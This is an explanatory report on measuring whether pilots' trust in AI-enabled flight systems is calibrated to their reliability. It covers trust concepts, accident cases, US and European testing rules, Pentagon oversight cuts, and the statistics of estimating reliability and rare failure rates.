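# Testing whether pilots' trust in AI-enabled flight systems matches the systems' reliability

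## What calibrated trust means in flight testing

Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with a system's actual reliability. The idea comes from research on people who supervise automatic machinery. Flight testers have adopted it because aircraft now carry artificial intelligence (AI) systems, from software that spots other traffic through a camera to software that flies the aircraft. Besides establishing how well such a system works, testers have to establish whether pilots rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, because a pilot can lose an aircraft by trusting a system too much or too little.

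An accident that predates today's AI systems shows the danger of too much trust. On 30 June 1994, an Airbus A330 took off from Toulouse on a test flight before certification. The crew meant to fly it on autopilot in extreme conditions, with simulated failures of the left engine and a hydraulic system. Australian Aviation's *Newsdesk* (1994) reported that it crashed 45 seconds after liftoff. Seven people died, including Airbus's chief test pilot. The Independent reported that the commission of inquiry found no failure of the aircraft or its engines. The many causes included a very rapid rotation at take-off and an autopilot mode for capturing a set altitude that had no protection against extreme pitch. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' summary also lists the crew's inability to identify the autopilot's mode and "the confidence of the crew in the expected reactions of the aircraft".

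Too little trust is harder to find in accident records, because the system that would have helped was switched off. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and Li (2023) report in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that it had saved 13 pilots since 2014. They also cite a study in which a pilot expected that pilots would probably turn such a system off after one mistake.

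In the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefing *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* on 21 September 2022, Colonel Dan Javorsek, who then directed the US operational test team for the F-35 fighter, compared the Air Force with the makers of self-driving cars (Javorsek, 2022). The car makers add automation feature by feature and keep a human on the loop, meaning a person who supervises and can intervene but does not approve each action. The Air Force, in Javorsek's account, was trying to jump from pilot assistance to full autonomy with one test aircraft and very few flight hours. The slides include a flowchart for judging whether a system is fit for flight test, and they propose using eye tracking to measure where a pilot's attention goes. They do not define "blind faith", which appears only in the title. A definition that fits the contrast is trust that does not respond to evidence about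 the system's reliability, even if the level of trust happens to be right.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Developing AI Trust*, a primer for defence testers, reports more than a hundred published definitions of trust in technology (Razin and Alexander, 2024). A test plan therefore has to set its own definitions, chiefly of trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is a person's belief that a system is dependable when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving the system in control. Trustworthiness is how dependable the system actually is.

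The distinction between trust and reliance follows Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which still supplies much of the field's vocabulary. The review treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance but does not determine it. A pilot may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or may follow an aid without trusting it because they are too overloaded to do anything else. Testers therefore cannot infer pilots' trust solely from records of what they did.

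The two errors that matter most in a cockpit are over-reliance and under-reliance, both of which are errors of behaviour. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong or outside the conditions it can handle. Under-reliance means rejecting it or switching it off when it is right. Older papers use the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly the same errors.

Trustworthiness depends on the task, the environment and the level of risk. David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses has proposed a three-part definition, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends to the US Department of the Air Force. Under this definition, a system is trustworthy if it dependably does what it should when people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and its intended users will dependably use it correctly. The third condition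 fairly describes the purpose of the whole test effort, but it is awkward in a measurement of trust because it makes pilots' behaviour part of the standard for judging that behaviour. It is cleaner to establish the system's own reliability first, then compare pilots' beliefs and behaviour with it.

### Why a matching level is not enough

Lee and See describe good trust by three properties. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and it is poor when a large change in capability barely changes the person's trust. Specificity can be functional or temporal. With high functional specificity, a pilot trusts one mode or sub-function differently from another, and with high temporal specificity, the pilot's trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

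Calibration alone is not enough, because a pilot's trust can match a system's reliability by luck. Suppose a camera-based aid warns pilots of conflicting traffic, and 90% of its warnings are correct. Two pilots are asked how likely the next warning is to be correct, and both answer 90%. One worked the figure out from the aid's record, while the other gives the same answer about every aid. Testers can't tell the two apart by questioning them while the aid's reliability stays at 90%. If the testers lower it to 60%, the first pilot's estimate should fall after some exposure, but the second pilot's will stay at 90%.

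Averages can hide the same fault. Suppose 95% of the invented aid's warnings are correct in clear air and 65% are correct when the camera faces a low sun, and five in six warnings come in clear air. Its overall reliability is (5 × 95 + 65) / 6, which is again 90%. One pilot puts the chance of a correct warning at 90% in both conditions. Another puts it at 94% in clear air and 70% in low sun, which also averages 90% across all warnings. The two pilots would score the same on a single question at the end of the week, but in low sun the first overestimates the aid's reliability by 25 percentage points and the second by 5.

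*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust in a trustworthy system can therefore be unwarranted if it has another cause. Researchers therefore usually test for warranted trust by varying how trustworthy a tool is and measuring how far people rely on it, as Benk and Sokol (2026) describe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. The inference from reliance to warranted trust is only as sound as the control over other factors that affect reliance, especially workload.

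Jacovi and Miller add a thought experiment that applies directly to pilots. In it, a classifier is right half the time on a two-way choice, no better than a coin toss, but its errors follow a pattern. A user who doesn't know the pattern seems to have no reason to trust the classifier. Once someone shows the user the pattern, the user can depend on the classifier in the cases where it tends to be right, even though it performs exactly as before. In flight-test terms, the user has gained boundary awareness, which is the operator's knowledge of where the operating envelope ends. The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which testers have established the system's reliability.

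The Patriot air-defence missile shows what happens when trust lacks functional specificity. Razin and Alexander recount that Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in the 2003 Iraq war, but also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three airmen. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system, and its earlier successes added to their confidence. Those successes were much stronger evidence that Patriot could hit missiles than that it could distinguish them from friendly aircraft. Prewar testing had included tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories, whereas friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the war.

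### What makes a learned system harder to judge

A conventional autopilot follows control laws that engineers wrote, so a tester can work out in advance what it should do at a given speed and attitude. It can still surprise pilots, as it did the Toulouse crew. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation instead of from hand-written rules, so the tester has no written control laws from which to predict what it should do.

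The decisions of an AI-enabled flight system are opaque. Javorsek's slides show a range of AI methods, from rule-based autopilots, which are very predictable and produce nothing new, to systems trained end to end, which offer "very little explainability" and a high potential for novelty. Razin and Alexander note that testers rarely get the code and the model's parameters, and that access might not help much because these systems pick up patterns that don't match what stands out to people. A pilot's sense of which situations are hard is therefore a poor guide to where the system will fail.

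Failure can also come abruptly, outside the conditions of training. The National Academies committee is certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software recognised pedestrians with high accuracy in simulation, but did much worse with people who jaywalked or walked beside a bicycle. A human driver would see these as small variations on a familiar sight. Similarly, a pilot may watch a learned system succeed fifty times and then see it fail without any gradual decline as a warning.

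With a traditional system, testing can stop at a fixed point, after which reliability changes slowly. But developers retrain a learned system when conditions in service drift away from the training data, and the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) treats each retrained model as a new version that needs its own evaluation. Systems that keep learning in service are even harder to test because they keep changing. A pilot's experience with last year's version may not apply to the new one, which may be better overall but worse in the one condition that pilot had learned to handle.

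AI-enabled flight systems differ from older equipment partly in degree. Javorsek compared the P-38 of the Second World War with the F-35 to argue that a modern fighter, with its interconnected subsystems, is already less predictable than testers tend to assume.

### What reliance means for different systems

Jacovi and Miller argue that trust is always trust in a particular contract, and that the contract must be explicit. For flight systems, the contract varies a good deal with the kind of system under test.

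| System | Reliance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory aid, such as the invented traffic aid | Acting on a warning, or on the absence of one | Manoeuvring on a false warning; neglecting to look outside because the aid is quiet | Ignoring a correct warning |
| Perception system, which identifies objects in sensor data | Accepting its picture of the outside world | Continuing on a wrong label or position | Discarding a correct detection |
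| Automatic recovery system, such as Auto GCAS | Leaving it armed and letting it finish its manoeuvre | Flying closer to the ground because it is there | Switching it off or fighting it |
| Agent that flies the aircraft | Leaving it in control | Taking over too late | Taking over when it is flying safely |
| Uncrewed wingman | Giving it a task without checking each step | Sending it on a task beyond its operating envelope | Leaving it idle, or watching it so closely that the pilot's own flying suffers |

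Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but it is the best-known system that takes control from a pilot, and its designers worked hard to prevent under-reliance. Their priorities, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The system waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up, so a pilot who is flying normally should never feel it act.

Automatic safety systems also make trust in an AI agent harder to measure. AI agents have flown the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights. Someone involved in its flight tests told The Air Current that automatic safety trips protected the aircraft so well that each test carried no more risk than ordinary F-16 flying. This resembles runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified monitor takes over when a learned system is about to leave safe limits. It is a sensible way to fly unproven software, but a safety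 pilot who sits calmly with hands off the controls may be trusting the trips and not the agent.

Calibrated trust is harder to define for uncrewed wingmen than for advisory aids. Konaev and colleagues describe the Air Force's Skyborg programme, which envisaged cheap autonomous drones flying with crewed fighters so that commanders could put sensors ahead of the pilots and accept the loss of some drones. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration requires a way to judge whether the machine was correct, along with a fixed set of goals and options. They accept it for well-defined problems but not as a general framework. Most of what an advisory aid does can be judged this way. For example, testers can establish whether another aircraft was on a collision course. But people may not agree, even after the flight, on whether a wingman chose the right tactic. Testers can still ask whether pilots' trust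 matches the wingman's reliability at specific tasks, such as staying inside its assigned airspace, keeping its distance or holding a sensor on a target. They would have no firm measure of overall reliability to compare with a single figure for trust in the wingman as a whole.

Who flies the test also matters. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its design requirements, while operational testing checks whether typical users can do the mission with it under realistic conditions. Test pilots who have worked with the engineers know about weak points in the system that squadron pilots won't, so even well-calibrated trust among test pilots is poor evidence of how a squadron will behave. Razin and Alexander add that trust takes time and repeated use to form, which makes one short session with new users a weak substitute for longer testing.

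## What military and civil authorities require testers to show

None of the main American and European documents on testing AI in aircraft sets a pass mark for calibrated trust. The Pentagon's binding manual requires testers to evaluate whether users have confidence in a system, but only non-binding guidebooks advise comparing users' trust with the system's performance. Civil rules require manufacturers to design for crew error but set no requirement about what pilots believe.

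### The Pentagon's binding manual

The strongest military text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024 and governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems across the department. It falls under the department's broader instruction of the same date, *DoDI 5000.98* (2024). The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, must approve any exception for a programme on that office's oversight list.

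Under the manual, the services' operational test agencies must collect the data they need to judge whether a system is effective and suitable. That judgement includes "human-machine integration". Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions across its operating envelope and when it leaves that envelope, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react before it harms the mission. They must also evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system".

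The item on confidence is the closest the manual comes to addressing trust, but it is a weak test. The glossary defines neither "confidence" nor "trust", and pilots can be confident in a system whether or not it deserves it. The pilot who answered 90% for every aid, whatever its record, has confidence and would count in the invented traffic aid's favour, while a pilot whose estimate fell when the testers made the aid worse might count against it.

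The items on prediction and unexpected behaviour are more useful. A pilot who can predict that the invented aid will do badly in low sun has boundary awareness, and a pilot who spots a false warning and ignores it has avoided over-reliance. A test team can therefore justify a full calibration study under the manual, although the manual does not require one.

Other provisions partly help. Every test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming, and the methods must include "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators", which would cover eye tracking of the kind Javorsek proposed. But the workload listed among the manual's measures is the amount of work the system can handle, and a trust trial also needs to measure the pilot's workload.

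The manual also requires testers to help reassess effectiveness when developers update a model or its performance drifts in service. Since human-machine integration is part of effectiveness, testers should recheck how users work with a retrained model as well as how accurate it is.

The manual's largest gap is its scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by making sequences of choices towards a goal, so it suits training software to fly an aircraft. The manual's list of questions about users therefore covers a camera that labels traffic but may not cover an agent that flies the aircraft. Testers still have a general duty to test such an agent under realistic conditions.

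### Advice to compare trust with performance

In April 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issued a framework on human systems integration that is much clearer about what to measure. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises it for government test teams. The framework covers 13 concepts and recommends an action for each. For trust and reliance, it recommends that testers measure users' trust across operational conditions and evaluate how well that trust matches the system's performance.

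Such a plan would require testers of the invented traffic aid to collect separate answers for clear air and low sun, rather than ask a single question at the end of the trial.

Several of the framework's other recommendations support the same comparison:

- **Mental models:** find out how users think the system works, and whether that picture lets them predict its behaviour.
- **Boundary awareness:** evaluate users' knowledge of the system's limitations.
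- **Workload:** measure it in normal conditions and, within safety limits, in abnormal ones.
- **Training quality:** assess it on representative users, and not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

The guidebook's summary defines trust as the belief that users can depend on a system "in any situation", which, read literally, describes blind faith better than calibrated trust. The guidebook also calls trust properly calibrated when *reliance* matches performance. This wording merges belief with behaviour, which Lee and See rightly kept separate. A team that followed it exactly could score pilots' actions without asking what they believed. But the recommended action calls for measuring trust itself, so the sensible reading is that teams should measure both trust and reliance.

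The framework lists behavioural tests, surveys and interviews as ways to carry out its recommendations, but says that several concepts still need new survey scales. For two of them, emergent behaviour and explanations of a system's output, it reports finding no ready-made measurements.

The guidebook is advisory, and its first release concentrates on learned systems. It treats software that follows human-written rules as ordinary software, so Auto GCAS falls outside its focus even though trust was central to that system's design. It introduces reinforcement learning but leaves fuller treatment to later releases.

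The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched in 2023 with the Pentagon's research and engineering office, is researching the missing measures. It develops methods for measuring whether people's trust in AI-enabled systems is warranted, but it has no authority to approve a system or impose requirements on a programme.

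### Autonomous systems

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) describes itself as "not a directive". It distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, and most of its advice concerns trustworthiness. It advises testers to establish when a system performs well, when it performs badly, and when its performance is not yet known.

The guidebook gives testers a smaller role in managing trust itself. Experience, education and personality affect how far someone trusts an autonomous system, and the guidebook makes military leaders responsible for managing those differences through education, training and operations. Its methods measure personal trust only in some cases. According to the executive summary, the Pentagon's models and measures for human-autonomy teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

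Its most practical advice on human involvement concerns changes of control. A single system may need a human's approval for one task, have a human on the loop for another, and act alone for a third. Testers should evaluate it with and without human involvement, including cases in which human intervention is expected but doesn't happen. They should also test the transitions between these arrangements. When an agent is flying the aircraft, a pilot who trusts it too much will take over too late during a transition.

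The scope of the September guidebook differs from that of the other two documents. It covers military systems that act independently in the physical world, and it excludes decision aids that do not physically act and the automation of tasks on human-operated systems. A test team therefore has to work out which documents apply to its own system:

| System | Manual 5000.101 (binding) | AI guidebook, February 2025 (advice) | Autonomy guidebook, September 2025 (advice) |
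|---|---|---|---|
| The invented traffic aid, if developers trained it on labelled images | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Auto GCAS, which follows hand-written rules | Open to argument | Outside its focus | Does not apply |
| Uncrewed wingman that uses supervised learning to identify objects | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Uncrewed wingman that learned its tactics by reinforcement learning | Does not apply to the tactics | Applies in outline | Applies |

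Autonomous weapons also come under DoD Directive 3000.09, which is binding. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomy, the directive requires rigorous and realistic testing, and further tests after changes to check that critical safety features still work. It does not formally cover autonomous systems that are not weapons, but the guidebook recommends applying the directive's principles to them.

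Britain similarly combines firm duties with general wording. The Ministry of Defence's *Joint Service Publication 936* (2024) directs how the department develops and uses AI. The department's 2022 AI principles require that "relevant individuals" appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, but leave each project to decide what counts as appropriate.

### A smaller office to enforce the manual

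The manual is still in force. It appears without amendment in the renamed Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to July 2026. The February 2025 guidebook is in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, updated to at least April 2026. The department's developmental test office, which produced both guidebooks, has headings for AI-enabled and autonomous systems on its website, *Developmental Test and Evaluation*.

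In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to drop any function that the law did not require or that duplicated others' work. Under the memo, which DefenseScoop quoted, the office would have 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. A defence official told the outlet that the office had employed 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order.

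The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors' finding that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight".

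Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross give detailed figures in a critical letter to Hegseth dated 12 August 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Citing GAO, they write that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The 126 figure is higher than DefenseScoop's starting figure, probably because it includes vacant posts. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. The order also ended support from contractors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, where David Tate developed his definition of trustworthiness. Staff lost access to the institute's central store of test data for about two months.

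Fast-track programmes get particularly little outside scrutiny. Scanlon (*Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some usual acquisition steps, were on the oversight list in February 2026. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to do so.

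These changes matter for trust because the manual's wording leaves much to judgement. A programme could ask pilots one question about their confidence and argue that it had met the requirement. A reviewer who knew the subject and had time to read the plan would probably send it back, but an official covering an unfamiliar area of warfare might not. The manual also applies to programmes off the oversight list, but the independent office does not review and approve their test plans.

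Outsiders can also learn less from past tests because, according to the letter, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as saving money. Congress has since required, in section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, that the defence secretary request enough money for the office to do its job. Warren and Norcross argue that the department is not meeting that requirement.

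A separate GAO review made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's test policies, including involving testers earlier and getting continuing input from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and disagreed with one. According to the Office of Senator Warren, the department had carried out none of them by August 2026. Regular input from users would give testers repeated chances to see how trust develops, unlike a single trial at the end of a programme.

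### Civil rules on crew error and AI

In civil aviation, a company seeking approval for a design must show the regulator that the design complies. The main binding rule on how crews use flight deck equipment, section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes, dates from 2013, before the current wave of AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely similar provision, CS 25.1302.

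Under the US rule, an applicant must show that trained, qualified crew can safely perform every task associated with the equipment's intended function. Equipment behaviour that matters to operations must be predictable and unambiguous, and the design must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. To the extent practicable, the equipment must also help crews manage the kinds of error reasonably expected in service. This last requirement does not cover errors of manual flying skill or malicious acts.

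Over-reliance is an error one can reasonably expect. If the hypothetical traffic aid went into an airliner, its maker would have to consider what happens when a pilot acts on a false warning, and might add a display that helps the pilot check whether the other aircraft is there. The maker would not have to show that the pilot's trust matched the aid's reliability. The requirement for predictable behaviour may be harder to meet, because a learned system can fail in conditions that look ordinary to a pilot.

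EASA's AI guidance covers in more detail how people and systems work together. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning applications, published in March 2024, classifies systems by their role. At Level 1, AI assists a person by improving the information available (1A) or supporting decisions (1B). Level 2 covers human-AI teaming. In cooperation (2A), the system does an agreed share of the work towards the person's goal. In collaboration (2B), the person and system share a goal and can adjust their strategy and division of tasks as they work. Issue 2 defers guidance on Level 3, which covers more advanced automation.

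The hypothetical traffic aid would be at Level 1, and an AI copilot that could renegotiate tasks in flight would be at 2B. The human factors objectives become more demanding at higher levels. They include supporting the user's awareness of the situation, building a shared picture between user and system, and helping people detect and recover from errors. Separate objectives cover the system's explanations. An applicant who met them all would remove several causes of misplaced trust. But the concept paper is guidance, and good design features do not show how pilots will rely on the finished system.

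Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. This requirement does not apply directly to aircraft, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes certain rules under aviation law.

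EASA's first step towards such rules was Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Level 1 and 2 systems, with means of compliance and guidance. The consultation ran until February 2026. The proposals are not binding until EASA adopts them, and even then a company may propose an alternative to an acceptable means of compliance.

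The FAA treats the human side in less detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans but creates no requirements for applicants. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and it favours introducing AI in steps, starting where the risk is lower. Another principle is to avoid personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. This caution is useful for trust surveys that ask pilots to rate an aid as they would a colleague.

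A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aeronautical products that use machine learning. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. The standard concerns how developers build and verify machine-learning components, so it would contribute mainly to trustworthiness. Even after publication, it would not be binding unless a regulator accepted it as a means of compliance.

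### Why there is no pass mark

Neither the military nor the civil texts set fixed numbers, but for different reasons. Civil regulators approve or reject a design based on all the evidence about whether it lets trained crews work safely. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomy argues that policy should specify outcomes, decisions and processes because specific metrics soon become outdated as technology changes. It also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

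The invented traffic aid shows how a target for trust could go wrong. If policy required pilots' estimates of the aid's reliability to fall within five percentage points of the true figure, the pilot who answers 90% in all conditions would pass on the overall average. The policy would therefore need a separate limit for each condition. But an instructor could then tell all the pilots the correct figures, 95% and 65%, on the morning of the test. They would all pass, and the testers would still not know whether any of them would reject a false warning in flight.

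This is a good argument against one number for every aircraft and system, but not against a programme choosing its own criterion. Without one, a test team can collect its results first and then decide that whatever match it found was close enough. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends performance thresholds that trigger intervention after a system enters service. But it warns that setting evaluation criteria too early in a contract can get in the way of machine-learning development, which often goes through several models before one is satisfactory.

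A reasonable compromise is to set the criterion between the early developmental trials and the operational trial, when the team knows where the system is weak but has not yet seen how typical users respond. The criterion fits naturally in the plan for evaluating human-machine teaming, which the Department of Defense manual already requires. If the programme is on the oversight list, the independent test office can challenge the criterion when it reviews the plan. Otherwise, the service that wants the system has to scrutinise the criterion itself.

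## Establishing how reliable the system is in each condition

Before testers can judge pilots' trust, they need a reliability figure for each condition that affects the system's performance. They can measure how often common errors occur with careful planning and routine statistics. They can't afford enough flying to measure the rate of rare failures that could destroy an aircraft, so they have to limit the consequences of those failures instead.

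### Dividing the operating envelope

Testers begin by listing the factors that could affect performance. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomy lists weather, terrain, background clutter, adversaries' actions and the roles of friendly forces. Weather alone includes visibility, cloud, precipitation and sun angle. There can be billions or trillions of combinations, so no programme can test them all.

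For the invented traffic aid, a team might choose five factors: visibility (clear or haze), the sun's position (ahead, to the side or behind), background (sky, land or sea), closing speed (low, medium or high) and the size of the other aircraft (small or large). That makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations. If the team spread 1,100 test encounters evenly, each combination would get about ten, which is too few to establish much about the aid's reliability in any of them.

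Testers therefore use design of experiments, a family of statistical methods for choosing a limited number of test points. A good design lets them estimate the effect of each factor and the most important interactions between factors. For example, haze might affect reliability much more when the sun is ahead.

These methods interpolate to estimate performance between test points. Interpolation works for most aircraft equipment because its behaviour changes smoothly, and physics explains the main exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a learned system's performance will change sharply. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that designed experiments tend to overestimate how predictable learned systems are. Failures can occur in scattered patches inside the operating envelope as well as at its edges. The invented aid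 might detect a white aircraft against cloud at three kilometres and at five, but miss it at four.

The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A designed experiment can measure average performance. To find the worst cases, testers choose each new test based on the results of the last one and look for failures between the planned test points. Automated search tools can do this in simulation, and can also find regions where the system's output changes rapidly, which are good candidates for flight testing.

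Testers should keep the results of deliberate searches for failures out of the reliability estimate. If half the encounters come from such searches, the measured failure rate will be much higher than the rate pilots meet in service.

### Estimating reliability from encounters

Suppose the team flies the hypothetical aid near other aircraft and scores each encounter. The aid is right if it warns of an aircraft on a conflicting course or gives no warning about one that is not. This score counts the conflicting aircraft that the aid missed, while the share of correct warnings used in earlier examples leaves them out.

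| Condition | Right | Encounters | Estimated reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 950 | 1,000 | 95% | 93.5% to 96.2% |
| Haze | 60 | 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| Both together | 1,010 | 1,100 | 91.8% | 90.0% to 93.3% |

If testers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true reliability. A simple approximation to the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of encounters the aid got right and n is the number of encounters. The table uses Wilson's method, which works better with small samples and with shares close to 0% or 100%.

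The combined figure of 91.8% depends on the share of test encounters that happened to be flown in haze. For a squadron that met haze in half its encounters, the aid would be right only (95 + 60) / 2 = 77.5% of the time. The combined interval is also narrow, which could give a reader false confidence in a figure that describes neither condition.

The width of the haze interval limits what testers can later conclude about pilots. A pilot who estimates the aid's reliability in haze at 68% may be correct, but one who estimates it at 90% is clearly too trusting. Testers would need about 5,000 haze encounters to make the haze interval as narrow as the clear-air one. About 370 would narrow it to roughly five percentage points either side of the estimate, which may be enough.

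These intervals also assume that encounters are independent, but encounters on the same sortie rarely are, because they share the same light, camera and target aircraft. Statisticians allow for this with a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of encounters per sortie and ρ is the correlation between results on the same sortie. If the 100 haze encounters came from five sorties of 20, and ρ was 0.1, the design effect would be 2.9. The 100 encounters would carry as much information as about 34 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 43% to 75%. Flying more sorties with fewer encounters on each would be a better use of the same budget.

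"Haze" may be too broad a category. The 60 successes could be 40 out of 50 in light haze and 20 out of 50 in thick haze, and a pilot would want to treat the two differently. But splitting the data widens the intervals, to about 67% to 89% for light haze and 28% to 54% for thick haze. Testers should choose the dividing lines before they see the results, because trying enough splits will turn up an apparent weakness by chance.

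Testers should also count missed traffic and false warnings separately. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes a hypothetical chemical-attack detector whose developers are rewarded for catching every attack. They therefore penalise misses so heavily in training that false alarms increase, possibly until the detector is useless on a mission. A traffic aid tuned the same way could detect almost all traffic but give so many false warnings that pilots learn to ignore it.

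### What a run without failures proves

Testers may never see the failures they fear most, such as the hypothetical aid missing a nearby aircraft on a collision course. If they see none, they can still put an upper limit on the failure rate.

If the chance of failure in each independent trial is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean run just 5% likely:

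(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 encounters without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For very small samples, they need the exact equation. Only ten encounters are available for each of the aid's 108 combinations, and even if none of the ten produces a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

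Drug-safety reviewers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they can also apply it to subgroups of patients, such as an age group. Flight testers can likewise apply it to a single condition, provided n counts only the trials in that condition. For example, a thousand encounters without a failure in clear air can't be used to set a limit on the failure rate in haze.

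The best-known result of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. The report calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so under the rule of three the cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

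A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it was below the human rate. If deaths occurred at the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Javorsek quotes the 275 million miles and asks how many hours the Air Force has. The comparison illustrates the shortage of test aircraft, but the figure depends on the rate of road deaths, so it is not a target for aviation. A flight programme has to start by defining which failures matter and what rate is acceptable. Javorsek proposes having full squadrons gather thousands of flight hours. Three thousand hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that failures occur less than about once in 1,000 hours.

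### Why flight hours cannot prove very rare failure rates

Civil avionics must meet a far stricter standard. Hobbs and Li put the permitted rate of catastrophic faults at around one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without such a fault. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

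In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli showed that better testing methods don't make it practical to confirm very low failure rates. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years with ten copies on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

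They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a corrected program's reliability from how much it improved as engineers fixed bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

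Running tests faster than a system operates in real use saves time only if the system receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check a system that receives one input a day in little more than a year. Flight controls take in data ten or more times a second, so tests at that speed would save no time. Testers must also determine whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it.

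Other specialists accept the problem but draw less sweeping conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all.

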